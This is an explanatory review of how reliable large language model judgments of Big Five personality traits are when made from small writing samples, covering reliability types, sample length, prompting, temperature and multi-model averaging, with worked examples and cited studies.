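# How reliable are language model personality judgments made from small samples of writing?

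## What a personality score from text measures, and how it is tested

Text-based personality assessment means estimating someone's personality from what they have written or said. For decades this required special software, and later models trained for the purpose. Now anyone can paste a few paragraphs into a large language model, a program like ChatGPT that writes text in response to instructions, and ask for personality scores.

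Suppose a woman called Ruth sends this to a friend:

> Long week. Leaving do on Monday, then the whole choir came back to ours on Tuesday, and at Thursday's open day I talked to so many parents I lost my voice. Saturday I am hiding. Still haven't done the invoices, and I lay awake half of last night about it.

Someone asks a model to read those 50 words, rate the writer from 1 to 5 on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and return only the numbers. The model replies 3, 2, 4, 4, 4. Ruth is fictional, but in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) sent a similar instruction to two OpenAI models, along with the Facebook updates of 1,000 people.

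If a language model reads Ruth's messages and gives her a 4 for extraversion, anyone relying on that score should want the same model to give a 4 again tomorrow and a different model to give a similar score. Ruth's messages from another time, such as a quiet fortnight in February, should also get about the same score. The score should agree with evidence from outside the text, such as her own answers to a personality test or the opinions of people who know her. Readers also need to know what a 4 means and whom she is being compared with.

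### The Big Five and the questionnaire

The five words in the instruction name the Big Five, the standard description of personality, which was itself derived from language. In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1934 asked people which adjectives they might use to describe someone. He then used factor analysis, a method that groups words whose ratings rise and fall together, and was surprised to find only five groups. Between the 1930s and the 1950s, others repeated the exercise on thousands of words, and their work led to the modern five.

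| Trait | What it takes in | A statement that high scorers agree with |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Intellectual curiosity, feeling for art, creative imagination | "Is curious about many different things" |
| Conscientiousness | Organisation, productiveness, responsibility | "Is dependable, steady" |
| Extraversion | Sociability, assertiveness, energy | "Is outgoing, sociable" |
| Agreeableness | Compassion, respectfulness, trust | "Has a forgiving nature" |
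| Neuroticism | Anxiety, depression, emotional volatility | "Worries a lot" |

The statements come from the BFI-2, a self-report questionnaire, in which people rate statements about themselves. Soto and John, who built it, describe its 60 statements in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*. Each trait has twelve, and each statement completes the phrase "I am someone who". People answer from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). If Ruth answers 4 to "Is outgoing, sociable", that counts as a 4 towards extraversion. If she also answers 4 to "Tends to be quiet", the scorer subtracts the answer from 6, so it counts as a 2. Her extraversion score is the average of her twelve scores. Half the statements are scored in reverse so that some people's habit of agreeing with almost anything cancels out.

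Suppose Ruth's twelve extraversion answers add up to 40, an average of 3.33. Among 1,000 adults who took the test on a personality website, Soto and John found an average extraversion score of 3.23, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.80. Ruth is therefore about as outgoing as most people, while a 4 would have put her nearly a full standard deviation above average. The same adults averaged 3.92 on openness, so a 4 on that trait is close to average. The model was given only a scale from 1 to 5, without these figures or any description of who counts as a 4.

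The questionnaire is also meant to measure traits, meaning how someone tends to be over months and years. Ruth's message about last week is mostly evidence of her state, meaning how she was at the time.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, gave models the transcripts of 555 interviews in which American adults talked about recent events in their lives. One participant described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. The model scored their extraversion at 4.5, but their own questionnaire answers gave a score of 2.0. Zhu and colleagues think the model mistook a busy week for a lasting trait. That is plausible, but this is one case, and the 2.0 is also rough because it comes from the BFI-10, a questionnaire with only two statements per trait.

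### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call a score like Ruth's reliable may mean any of four things, which are easiest to tell apart by what changes between the two scores being compared.

| Name | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-run stability | Writer, text, prompt, model | Nothing except the run |
| Cross-model agreement | Writer, text, prompt | The model |
| Retest stability | Writer, prompt, model | The text, and the date of writing |
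| Convergent validity | Writer | The whole method: model on one side, questionnaire or other accepted measure on the other |

Zhu and colleagues measured three of these on the same set of interviews, and the results differ a lot. They ran a small OpenAI model three times over 50 of the transcripts, shuffling the order of the segments. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was between 0.81 and 1.00 for the five traits. Three different models given the same plain prompt agreed less well, at 0.54 to 0.76. The highest correlation between any model's trait scores and the participants' own answers was 0.25, for conscientiousness. The team could not measure retest stability because each participant gave only one interview.

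The vocabulary makes that gap easy to miss. An earlier preprint on the same interviews, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), called the agreement among the three runs "test–retest reliability" and counted it as a key strength. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of how psychologists use language models, defines that term as the stability of scores when the same instrument is given to the same entity on separate occasions. Running the model again is therefore a retest for a psychologist studying the model itself, but for anyone interested in Ruth, three runs over her 50 words still amount to one sitting. The later version of the study uses "inference stability" instead, which is a better term.

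Low and colleagues see loose terms as part of a wider double standard. Researchers would not publish a new questionnaire without testing whether people's scores hold over time and agree with other measures, but they mostly test text models only on whether they reproduce the labels that human coders assigned.

### Scores that repeat and are still wrong

Here are made-up extraversion scores for Ruth and four other people. The questionnaire scores are whole numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

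| Writer | Questionnaire | Model, first run | Model, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anna | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Ruth | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Dev | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Joe | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The two runs match on every line, so re-running the model would not by itself reveal a problem. Yet Joe, by his own account the most outgoing of the five, gets a 2, and Anna, who is nearly the quietest, gets a 5. This can happen if the model responds to a feature of the text that has little to do with extraversion, such as exclamation marks, which are the same in every run.

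The correlation, r, measures how similarly two columns rank people. Every column here has an average of 3. To calculate r, we multiply each person's distances from 3 in the two columns, counting distances below 3 as negative, and add up the products. Colm is 2 below in both the questionnaire and the first run, so he contributes 4. Anna is 1 below in one and 2 above in the other, so she contributes −2. Ruth and Dev contribute 0, and Joe contributes −2. The total is 0. Dividing it by 10, the largest total possible with these numbers, gives an r of 0, which means there is no linear relation. For the model's two runs, the same method gives a total of 10 and an r of 1.

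If the model had instead scored the five people 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, it would have swapped Colm with Anna and Dev with Joe, but otherwise got the order right. The total would be 8, and r would be 0.8.

The correlation r does not reflect the level of the scores. If one model gives three people 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, r is 1, although the models differ by two points on every person. The intraclass correlation (ICC) can account for this difference. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) explains it as the variance of interest divided by that variance plus all unwanted variance, where variance is the standard deviation squared. In the example, the variance between the three people is 1, and the unwanted variance between the models' averages, 2 and 4, is 2. The ICC is therefore 1 / (1 + 2), about 0.33.

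That version is the absolute-agreement ICC. There is also a consistency ICC, which ignores a constant difference between judges and would be 1 here. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both when they differ, since a gap is a sign of systematic bias. Researchers often treat values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent. Below 0.5, the unwanted variance is larger than the variance of interest. The ICC also depends on who is in the sample. If all the writers are about equally outgoing, there is little variance of interest, so the ICC will be low however carefully the model scores them.

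The interview figures depend on which version of the ICC is used. In the preprint by Zhu and colleagues, the repeated-run figure is a consistency ICC for the average of three runs, while the cross-model figure is an absolute-agreement ICC for single scores, which is a stricter test. Some of the drop between the two figures therefore comes from the stricter ICC, not from switching models.

A personality score can have a good r or ICC without it being clear what the score means. Following the professional standards for psychological testing, Lin treats validity as an argument, supported well or badly by evidence, for a particular interpretation of a score. Lin also cites a stricter condition from the test theorist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, that the attribute must exist and changes in it must cause changes in the score. For Ruth's score to meet this condition, a shyer Ruth who lived through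 the same week would have had to write something that scored below 4.

### What questionnaires achieve

Soto and John had 110 students take the BFI-2 twice, about eight weeks apart. The correlation between the two sittings was 0.84 for extraversion, 0.83 for conscientiousness, 0.81 for neuroticism, and 0.76 for both agreeableness and openness, averaging 0.80. Retest studies often use an interval of a month or two, which is long enough for people to forget most of their answers but too short for many of them to have really changed.

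Those figures are the natural benchmark for retest stability in text scores, but the comparison puts text scores at somewhat of a disadvantage. The students, all from psychology courses at one large university, answered the same 60 statements both times, whereas someone who writes two messages eight weeks apart will rarely write about the same thing. One message is also more like a few questionnaire items than the full set, and adding writing samples makes a text score more stable, much as adding items does for a questionnaire. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* page offers forms of 30 and 15 items, but the makers recommend the full version for most studies because it is more reliable and more valid.

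The same research gives two benchmarks for convergent validity. Soto and John compared the BFI-2 with four Big Five questionnaires built by other psychologists and found average correlations of 0.72 to 0.82. For 184 students, someone who knew the student well, usually a friend or partner, also filled in the form about them, and these ratings correlated with the students' own answers at 0.56 on average. A correlation of 0.25 between interview scores and self-report is well below both, although noise in the ten-item questionnaire will have lowered it somewhat.

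### From word counts to prompts

The General Inquirer, a 1960s program, counted how often words from prepared lists appeared in a text. Each list represented a psychological theme. The program inspired Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which researchers still use widely. The method is transparent because anyone can look up which words raised the count.

Social media then gave researchers large amounts of text from people who had also taken a personality test, which word lists had lacked. MyPersonality, a Facebook application, let users complete proper questionnaires and donate their status updates to research. Researchers could use this data to train a model to predict scores from words. Peters and Matz cite correlations of 0.26 to 0.41 between one such system's scores and self-reports, with an average of 0.37.

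*A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (Gjurković, 2025) uses 17 million Reddit comments by more than 10,000 users, some of whom had posted their own Big Five results. Personality predictions had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with those results. The same comments predicted gender with over 90% accuracy and age with correlations of up to 0.7. Gjurković warns that differences in age or gender can therefore be mistaken for differences in personality.

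Models of that kind need text from many writers with known scores before they can judge a new writer. Zero-shot prompting removes that requirement by asking a model for a judgment without giving it examples or training it for the task. Ruth's numbers came from this method. Peters and Matz used it on up to 200 Facebook updates per person and got an average correlation of 0.29, a little below the trained system.

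Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial models score people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, the models answered personality questions as each person would have, whereas Ruth's models simply rated the text. Wright and colleagues report agreement with self-report that matched or beat established benchmarks, including the agreement between people and those who know them. Zhu and colleagues had published their far weaker interview results less than three months earlier.

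## How much writing is needed

The interview transcripts behind those weak results averaged 2,955 words (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*), whereas Wright and colleagues got much better results from brief texts. So more words do not guarantee a better score. Below a certain length, though, any score is mostly luck, and Ruth's message shows why.

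Ruth's message has three cues for extraversion: the leaving do, the choir and the open day. It has one for conscientiousness, the unfinished invoices, and one for neuroticism, a bad night. Nothing in it has much to do with openness, but the model gave her a 3 because the instruction asked for five numbers. If she had finished the invoices on Wednesday, she would probably not have mentioned them, and the model would have had no evidence for her conscientiousness score.

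More writing provides more cues, so what happened to the writer in any one week matters less. It helps far less with a trait that rarely shows in someone's writing. A developer can write thousands of words of code review comments without revealing whether they enjoy parties. In the interviews studied by Zhu, Maharjan and their co-authors, openness remained hard to predict with most of the methods they tried. They suspect a similar reason, that conscientiousness and agreeableness show more strongly in how people talk.

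### What pooling samples does

Psychologists use the Spearman-Brown formula to work out how much a questionnaire gains from extra items, and it applies equally to extra samples of text. Let R be the reliability of one sample, meaning the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between writers. Researchers can estimate it by correlating the scores from two separate samples by the same people. If a model scores k samples separately and someone averages the results, then:

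reliability of the average = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

Suppose one message per writer gives a reliability of 0.4. Four messages would give a reliability of 4 × 0.4 / (1 + 3 × 0.4), or about 0.73.

In single-message scores, real differences between writers account for 0.4 of the variance and noise for the other 0.6. Averaging four messages keeps the real part at 0.4 and, if the noise in one message is unrelated to the noise in the next, cuts the noise to a quarter, 0.15. The reliability of the average is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or 0.73. It is 0.57 with two messages, 0.84 with eight and 0.91 with sixteen, so each doubling beyond two messages adds less.

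A starting value of 0.4 is, if anything, too high for a single message. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored two consecutive years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians. Scores from the two years correlated at between 0.44, for conscientiousness, and 0.60, for openness, even though each score was based on a whole year of posts.

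Each model also ran ten times over the same posts. For conscientiousness, GPT-4o's reliability across runs was 0.699 for a single run and 0.959 for the average of ten, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. But the extra runs only average out the model's own variation.

More reliable scores also agree better with questionnaires, but the correlation rises only with the square root of the reliability. Raising reliability from 0.4 to 0.73 multiplies the correlation by about 1.35, so a correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.27. Even unlimited text would raise it only to 0.32. The Italian data fit this pattern well. GPT-4o's extraversion scores correlated with self-report at 0.18 using one year of posts, 0.21 using the other, and 0.22 when the two years were averaged. If a model relies on the wrong cues, more text will mostly make its mistakes more consistent.

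### Twenty status updates or two hundred

Peters and Matz published one of the first tests of this with language models. They randomly selected 1,000 adults from the MyPersonality data who had completed a 100-item version of the IPIP questionnaire and posted at least 200 status updates. The average age was 24, and 63% were women. They used each person's latest 200 updates, about 3,400 words at 17 words each.

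Peters and Matz split the 200 updates into ten batches of 20 because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not process them all at once. The model scored each batch, and they averaged the scores. They repeated the whole process three times and averaged the results.

The overall correlation of 0.29 combines 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did best on openness (0.33), followed by extraversion and agreeableness (both 0.32), neuroticism (0.29) and conscientiousness (0.26). The differences between traits were small enough to be due to chance. The models' errors tended to be larger for men.

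Peters and Matz scored each batch of 20 updates separately, so they could check how accuracy changed from one batch (about 340 words) to all ten. Accuracy grew with more text, but the first 20 updates already gave a substantial share of the models' maximum accuracy, and most correlations came close to their maximum well before 200 updates. Accuracy for openness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism kept improving as updates were added, while accuracy for conscientiousness levelled off earlier.

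The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a curve of about this shape. If one batch had a reliability of 0.4, four batches would reach roughly nine-tenths of the correlation that ten would. The early flattening therefore doesn't show that a model can learn most of what there is to know about someone from 340 words. The curve also comes from people who posted at least 200 times on Facebook between 2007 and 2012, and a batch from an occasional poster may be less informative.

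### How far one person's score moves

A correlation across 1,000 people does not show how much Ruth's score would change if someone picked a different set of her messages. In *On the Stability of Online Language Features*, Haber (2015) measured this for word-count methods, using tweets, emails from staff at the energy company Enron, and posts from a large firm's internal blogs, forums and wikis.

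Haber took people who had written a great deal and calculated their Big Five scores from all of it, using a published formula that weights LIWC's word categories. Haber then scored smaller samples from each person and measured how far those scores were from the full-text scores, in percentile points. If all of Ruth's messages put her at the 35th percentile for extraversion and ten of them put her at the 50th, the error is 15 points.

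Among people with at least 15,000 words of text, the average error fell below 10 points only when samples reached 4,000 to 5,000 words. Many individuals were further off than the average, and Haber estimated that being 95% confident of a small error would take much more text. Emails needed the most words and tweets the fewest. The test is also lenient, because each sample was part of the text it was compared with and the comparison involved no questionnaire, so it measures only how well a sample represents the rest of a person's writing.

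Samples of consecutive messages strayed further than samples drawn at random from the same person's history. Four messages that Ruth sends in one week involve the same parties and invoices, and perhaps the same bad mood, so their noise does not cancel as the formula assumes. If half of the 0.6 in the earlier example is noise common to everything she writes that week, four messages give 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.075), or about 0.52 instead of 0.73. Adding more messages from that week could not raise the figure above 0.57. A sample of a given length is therefore better spread over time, though Haber could not say over how long.

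Adding text from another source to a small sample is also risky. In Haber's comparison of Twitter, email and company platforms, 54 of LIWC's 68 word categories differed by a large margin, and swearing was 70 times as common on Twitter as in the business text. An openness score that was high for Twitter would have been at the low end for the wikis, while an extraversion score that was high for the wikis would have been at the low end for Twitter. Haber did not compare the same people across platforms, so some of the difference may come from who uses each one. Whatever the cause, tweets and wiki edits need separate comparison groups before anyone averages their scores.

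van Mil, Rastogi and Zaidman (2021), in *Promises and Perils of Inferring Personality on GitHub*, looked for the point where extra words stop helping. They fed software developers' comments to three tools that predate language models like ChatGPT, one of them a commercial product from IBM that the company has since withdrawn. For 4,346 developers with enough text, they scored the first 100, 600, 1,200 and 3,000 words. They could check accuracy only against the 267 people, at most, who had filled in a 44-item questionnaire.

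For most traits, the tools stopped improving by 600 to 1,200 words, and van Mil et al. expected no further gains after 3,000. However, agreeableness scores kept improving up to 3,000 words with two of the three tools, and two combinations of tool and trait showed no consistent pattern. Their claim that texts under 100 words give unreliable scores has weaker support, because they based it on the IBM tool's minimum length and excluded writers with shorter texts without testing them.

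They also found that removing blocks of code cut the error by up to 36%, depending on the trait and tool, and removing web addresses cut it by up to 18%. Haber had likewise dropped retweets and quoted emails. A word count should include only what the person wrote, so a long email thread can be a very short sample.

### Length tests with newer models

Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, gave GPT-4o the tweets of 294 people, most of whom had supplied exactly 100, and then reduced the number of tweets. The correlations between the model's scores and a self-report questionnaire fell towards zero for every trait, but the model's confidence in each score, which it rated from 0 to 1, dropped only a little. Even with all the tweets, its openness scores had a correlation of −0.04 with the questionnaire and an average confidence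 of 0.79. Asking a model whether it has enough text is therefore not a useful check.

In the same paper, one 20-minute essay per student gave correlations of 0.24 to 0.28, better than 100 tweets on all five traits. The tweets may have done worse because they were compared with a cruder measure of personality, a ten-item questionnaire, but continuous prose probably also gives a model more useful information than the same number of words in fragments. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) reports a median length of 726 words for essays like these, 318 for one public set of Facebook users, and only 25 for the Reddit posts in a third collection. Studies of "personality from text" can therefore differ almost thirtyfold in how much text the model had to read.

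With the interviews, Zhu and colleagues got correlations near zero from GPT-4o mini when it saw only about 100 words. Their best result, 0.22, came at about 1,000 words, and the full transcripts did no better. The 2026 follow-up gave GPT-5 mini the full transcripts, and its best correlation was 0.16. After training on other participants' questionnaire scores, however, GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.72 for conscientiousness from the same material. Part of that correlation may come from recognising which of five groups, such as firefighters or students, a speaker belonged to. Still, a shortage of words is unlikely to explain the low correlations from the models without this training.

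The most recent test seems to contradict Peters and Matz. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the posts of 125 Facebook users and had them fill in the 60-statement BFI-2 as each user would. More text did not systematically reduce the error. GPT-4's error stayed about level, while the errors of three small open models fluctuated, and one of those models produced unusable answers when given more than roughly 3,500 words.

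But error here means the average distance between the predicted score and the real one, and a model can keep that small by guessing near the middle for everybody. One of the small models, Gemma, was off by 0.49 points on openness when it had the user's posts and by 0.47 when it had none. If a model does equally well with no text, its error can't show much benefit from extra text. Similarly, in the interview study, the shortest excerpts gave the smallest errors for extraversion and openness, although their correlations were close to zero. The correlations are the better guide for deciding how much writing to collect.

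Which words a model gets can matter as much as how many. *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, a review of judgments made from brief excerpts, describes an experiment in which Hall and colleagues cut students' two-page personal stories into fifths and had people judge the writers' personalities. Longer excerpts generally led to better judgments of extraversion, agreeableness and openness. For neuroticism, people judged better from every partial version than from the complete story, because the last fifth gave them no accurate information about that trait.

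Methods that learn from counts of single words seem to need far more text than language models do. Gjurković trained such a system to predict Reddit users' results on the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into types, and it kept improving up to about 1,000 comments per person. Language models level off much sooner in these tests, but the newest model tested, GPT-5 mini, dates from August 2025. Stronger models may be able to use more of the information in a long sample.

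### Five words can be enough if the writer is asked

Sikström, Valavičiūtė and Kajonius (2025), in *Personality in just a few words*, asked 663 people to describe in five words either themselves or someone high in one of the Big Five traits. They scored the answers with GPT-4 and an older language model, BERT. From those five words, the models identified the right trait with up to 10% higher accuracy than a 30-item rating scale did.

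This does not conflict with Haber's figure of 4,000 words, because the people in the Lund study had already done the judging. If Ruth describes herself as "sociable, warm, disorganised, anxious, musical", she is summarising decades of watching herself, and the model only has to match her adjectives to trait names. Her message about the choir and the invoices contains no such summary. Also, half of the task was to describe a type of person, which tests whether people and models understand the traits, not whether a model can judge a stranger's personality.

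Asking questions can also make a model's judgments agree better with self-report. Di Cursi and colleagues' 2025 review describes an experiment with 600 Americans in which a chatbot's personality scores agreed best with self-report, at about 0.45, when it had set out to assess the person, and least when it had acted as an ordinary assistant. Questioning the writer, where possible, is worth doing before collecting thousands of words. However, people can present themselves as they like, and their answers agree with a self-report questionnaire partly because both express their own view of themselves.

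### What each length can support

The lengths below count only words the person composed. They are rough because they combine results from word-count tools and language models, and the 2026 interview paper lists a systematic test of transcript length as future work.

| Text from one person | What a score can support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | No trait judgment, whatever confidence the model reports | Correlations near zero in the shortest interview excerpts of Zhu and colleagues, and falling towards zero as Piastra and Catellani removed tweets |
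| 300 to 400 words | Weak comparisons across hundreds of people | 20 updates gave Peters and Matz a substantial share of the accuracy of 200 |
| 600 to 1,200 words | Group research on most traits, with little to gain from collecting more; agreeableness may need 3,000 | Older tools tested by van Mil and colleagues; the interview correlations peaked at about 1,000 |
| 3,000 to 5,000 words, spread over time | A score that is on average about 10 percentile points from the person's own long-run score, but correlates with self-report at only about 0.3 | Haber for the first figure, with word counts; Peters and Matz for the second, at about 3,400 words |
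| Well over 5,000 words, spread over time | A steady score for one named person, which may still be wrong | Haber's estimate for 95% confidence |
| Five words of self-description | How the person sees themselves | Sikström and colleagues |

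## Getting a score and checking that it repeats

Once someone has collected enough of Ruth's writing, they can ask the model directly for five trait scores, or they can have it fill in a personality questionnaire as Ruth would and then score the answers by the usual rules.

### Trait ratings or questionnaire answers

Asking for the scores directly takes one short prompt, which returns five numbers. But the prompt doesn't define what a 4 for conscientiousness means, so the score depends on how the model interprets the scale. A questionnaire breaks the trait into statements such as "Does a thorough job" and "Tends to be lazy", and the model's answers are scored in the same way as Ruth's own.

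Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, compared the two methods on 102 interviews, using GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They concluded that the questionnaire method was more accurate, but their main measure was the gap between the model's average score and the participants' average. The questionnaire method reduced GPT-4o's gap for agreeableness from 0.15 points to 0.05, but increased its gap for extraversion from 0.51 to 0.60 and GPT-4o mini's gap for conscientiousness from 0.16 to 0.48. The models also did not rank people well. Their answers to the ten individual statements correlated with the participants' own at between −0.22 and 0.26.

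A model can also fill in the questionnaire badly. Di Cursi and colleagues had models answer the BFI-2 as particular Facebook users, based on their posts. In a second test, they replaced the posts with each person's real Big Five scores. Only GPT-4 gave answers that convincingly matched those scores, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. The smaller models' answers did not reflect the scores reliably, even though the scores were in the prompt.

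The same team compared putting all 60 statements in one prompt with sending each statement separately, which takes 60 times as many requests. The posts seemed to help more with the single prompt. One small model, Llama 3.1, had an error on agreeableness of 1.33 points without the posts and 0.68 with them, but much of that gain came from how poor its answers were without them. GPT-4, answering one statement at a time, improved only from 0.69 to 0.60, but its final error was smaller.

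These findings don't establish whether it is better to ask a model for direct ratings or to have it answer a questionnaire as the person. Wright and colleagues got strong results when they had models answer as the person, which is a reason to try it, but their texts and models also differed from those in the weaker studies. Direct ratings are a sensible start, and questionnaire answers are worth the extra effort when someone wants to compare the model's score with a questionnaire score statement by statement.

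### The scale

If a model uses the questionnaire's own scale and labels, its scores can be compared with participants' scores in level as well as ranking. Marengo and colleagues used their questionnaire's scale of 1 to 7, but their prompt labelled the ends "very low" and "very high", while participants had answered on a scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". They suspect this mismatch explains some of the difference between the models' average scores and the participants'.

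A finer scale produces fewer ties, and a model that gives nearly everyone a 3 or a 4 can hardly rank them. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had models rate signs of psychological problems in one-minute audio diaries on a scale from 0 to 100, the same range that participants used to rate themselves each day. Free-form lists of traits, which may differ from run to run, are harder to compare than scores on any of these scales.

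The low end of the scale needs careful wording. In the direct prompt that Zhu, Jin and Coifman used, a 1 meant that the response showed "little to no alignment" with the trait. A model following that guide should give Ruth a 1 for openness, as if she had no curiosity, because nothing in her message bears on openness. Di Cursi and colleagues let the model answer "NA" when the text was too short or irrelevant, so it didn't have to give a score without evidence.

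### Reasoning before the number

A prompt can also tell the model to pick out the relevant cues and weigh them before it gives a score. This is called chain-of-thought prompting, and it lets a reader compare the model's stated reasons with the text. In the 555-interview benchmark, however, Zhu and colleagues found that it did not consistently improve agreement with the questionnaire, and agreement between models fell to ICCs of 0.11 to 0.34. The stated reasons often focused on striking but misleading details. In the 2026 follow-up by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 mini also did poorly with both kinds of prompt.

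In an earlier experiment, described in a 2025 review by Di Cursi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was better at sorting writers into high and low on each trait when it reasoned first. For scores on a scale, asking for the numbers alone is the better default. Asking for reasons on a few texts can still help in spotting a bad cue, although the reasons a model writes may not be what produced its number.

### Temperature

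A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Before each token it calculates a score, z, for every possible candidate. The program converts these scores to probabilities and draws a token at random. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates:

probability of a token = exp(z / T) ÷ the sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens

Suppose that for Ruth's extraversion, "4" has a z of 2.0, "3" has a z of 1.9 and every other score has a much lower z. Ruth gets a 4 in about 52% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in about 62% at 0.2. At zero, the program skips the draw and takes the top candidate, so she gets a 4 every time.

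That 4 is no better supported than it was at a temperature of 1. The setting only hides how close the decision was. Ten runs at the higher temperature would average about 3.5, which describes the model's judgment better. Two policies are therefore reasonable. Ringwald and colleagues set the temperature to zero for consistency, and Marengo and colleagues set it to 0.5 and averaged ten runs.

Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. Providers usually process many customers' requests together in batches whose size depends on how busy the service is, and a different batch size can change the order of addition. If "4" and "3" are almost equally likely scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model gives.

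Each chosen token becomes part of the text that the model continues from, so one early change can alter everything after it. This can happen in hundreds of places in a page of reasoning, but in only a few in a list of five digits. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, makes the draws repeatable but doesn't affect rounding. The effect can be very small. Di Cursi and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments up to five times at a temperature of zero and got nearly identical results. Some models, including GPT-5 mini in the interview benchmark, have no temperature setting.

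### One model or several

Averaging the scores of several models cancels errors they do not share. Ringwald and colleagues averaged six models because they had found the average more robust than any single model. However, averaging cannot remove errors that all the models make, such as mistaking a busy week for an outgoing personality. The average also changes whenever a company withdraws or replaces one of the models.

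Marengo and colleagues' study of Facebook posts shows how much a second model adds. It also compares the same people's scores across repeat runs, models and periods, and with their self-reports.

### Two years of Facebook posts

Marengo and colleagues recruited their 1,214 Italians through a Facebook app between March and June 2018. About three-quarters were women, and about three-quarters were aged 18 to 25. Each person filled in the TIPI once. This questionnaire has two statements per trait.

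The study's two time points use different sets of posts. One set covers the 12 months before the person took the questionnaire and averages 35 entries, and the other covers the 12 months before that and averages 59. Because the models judged different text at each time point, a difference between someone's two scores can come from a change in the person or in what they wrote about, as well as from the model.

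Each entry included the date, the person's status text, a description of anything they had shared, and the number of Likes. The models therefore received more than the person's own words, and the number of Likes may partly reflect how sociable someone is.

The prompt described the high and low ends of each trait with adjectives, listed the year's entries in order and asked for five ratings from 1 to 7. For each person and year, the team sent the prompt ten times to GPT-4o and ten times to Gemini 1.5 Pro, with no memory between requests, for a total of 48,560 requests. They averaged each set of ten before making any other comparison.

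| Trait | Repeat runs, Gemini | Repeat runs, GPT-4o | Gemini against GPT-4o | One year's posts against the other's | Scores against self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Extraversion | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Neuroticism | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

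The repeat-run figures are absolute-agreement ICCs for single runs. Both they and the comparison between models use the most recent year of posts. The comparison between years averages the two models, and the comparison with self-report averages both models and both years. The last three columns (between models, between years and with self-report) are rank correlations adjusted for age and sex, so they are only roughly comparable with the ICCs. Even so, agreement falls from left to right for every trait.

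The study's abstract gives higher figures for self-report, from 0.18 to 0.31, because it corrects for noise in the TIPI. The correction divides each correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. For agreeableness the reliability was 0.32, so 0.14 becomes 0.14 / √0.32, or about 0.25. This estimates how well the scores would agree with a noise-free questionnaire. The estimate may be too high, because the 0.32 measures how closely answers to the trait's two statements agree, and short questionnaires often choose statements that cover different sides of a trait.

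The levels of the scores were also wrong. Both models scored people too low on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and somewhat too high on extraversion. For conscientiousness, the average error of the combined scores was 2.01 points on the seven-point scale, about the same as the 2.05 points for random numbers. The scores still ranked people slightly better than chance.

Averaging Gemini's scores with GPT-4o's barely changed the correlations with self-report. With both years averaged, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.23 for extraversion and from 0.12 to 0.14 for agreeableness, fell from 0.14 to 0.13 for neuroticism, and did not change for the other two traits. But averaging the models made some scores steadier from one year to the next. For conscientiousness, the correlation between years was 0.37 for GPT-4o, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.44 for their average.

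### Rewording the prompt

Rerunning the same prompt shows how much a score depends on chance, but finding out how much it depends on the wording requires rewording the prompt. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists the two as separate kinds of reliability evidence. Rewording resembles what test makers call parallel forms, two versions of an exam that should give a student the same mark. Lin cites an experiment in which changing the label "Case 1" to "(A)" altered models' moral judgments.

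In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi and colleagues had GPT-4 and four small open models (Phi-3, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) judge whether each Big Five trait was present or absent in student essays, Facebook posts and Reddit comments. They ran the open models with a short prompt and with a longer one that added descriptions and adjectives for the trait. To save time and money, they ran GPT-4 with only the short prompt. Across the three collections of text and five traits, this made 135 experiments.

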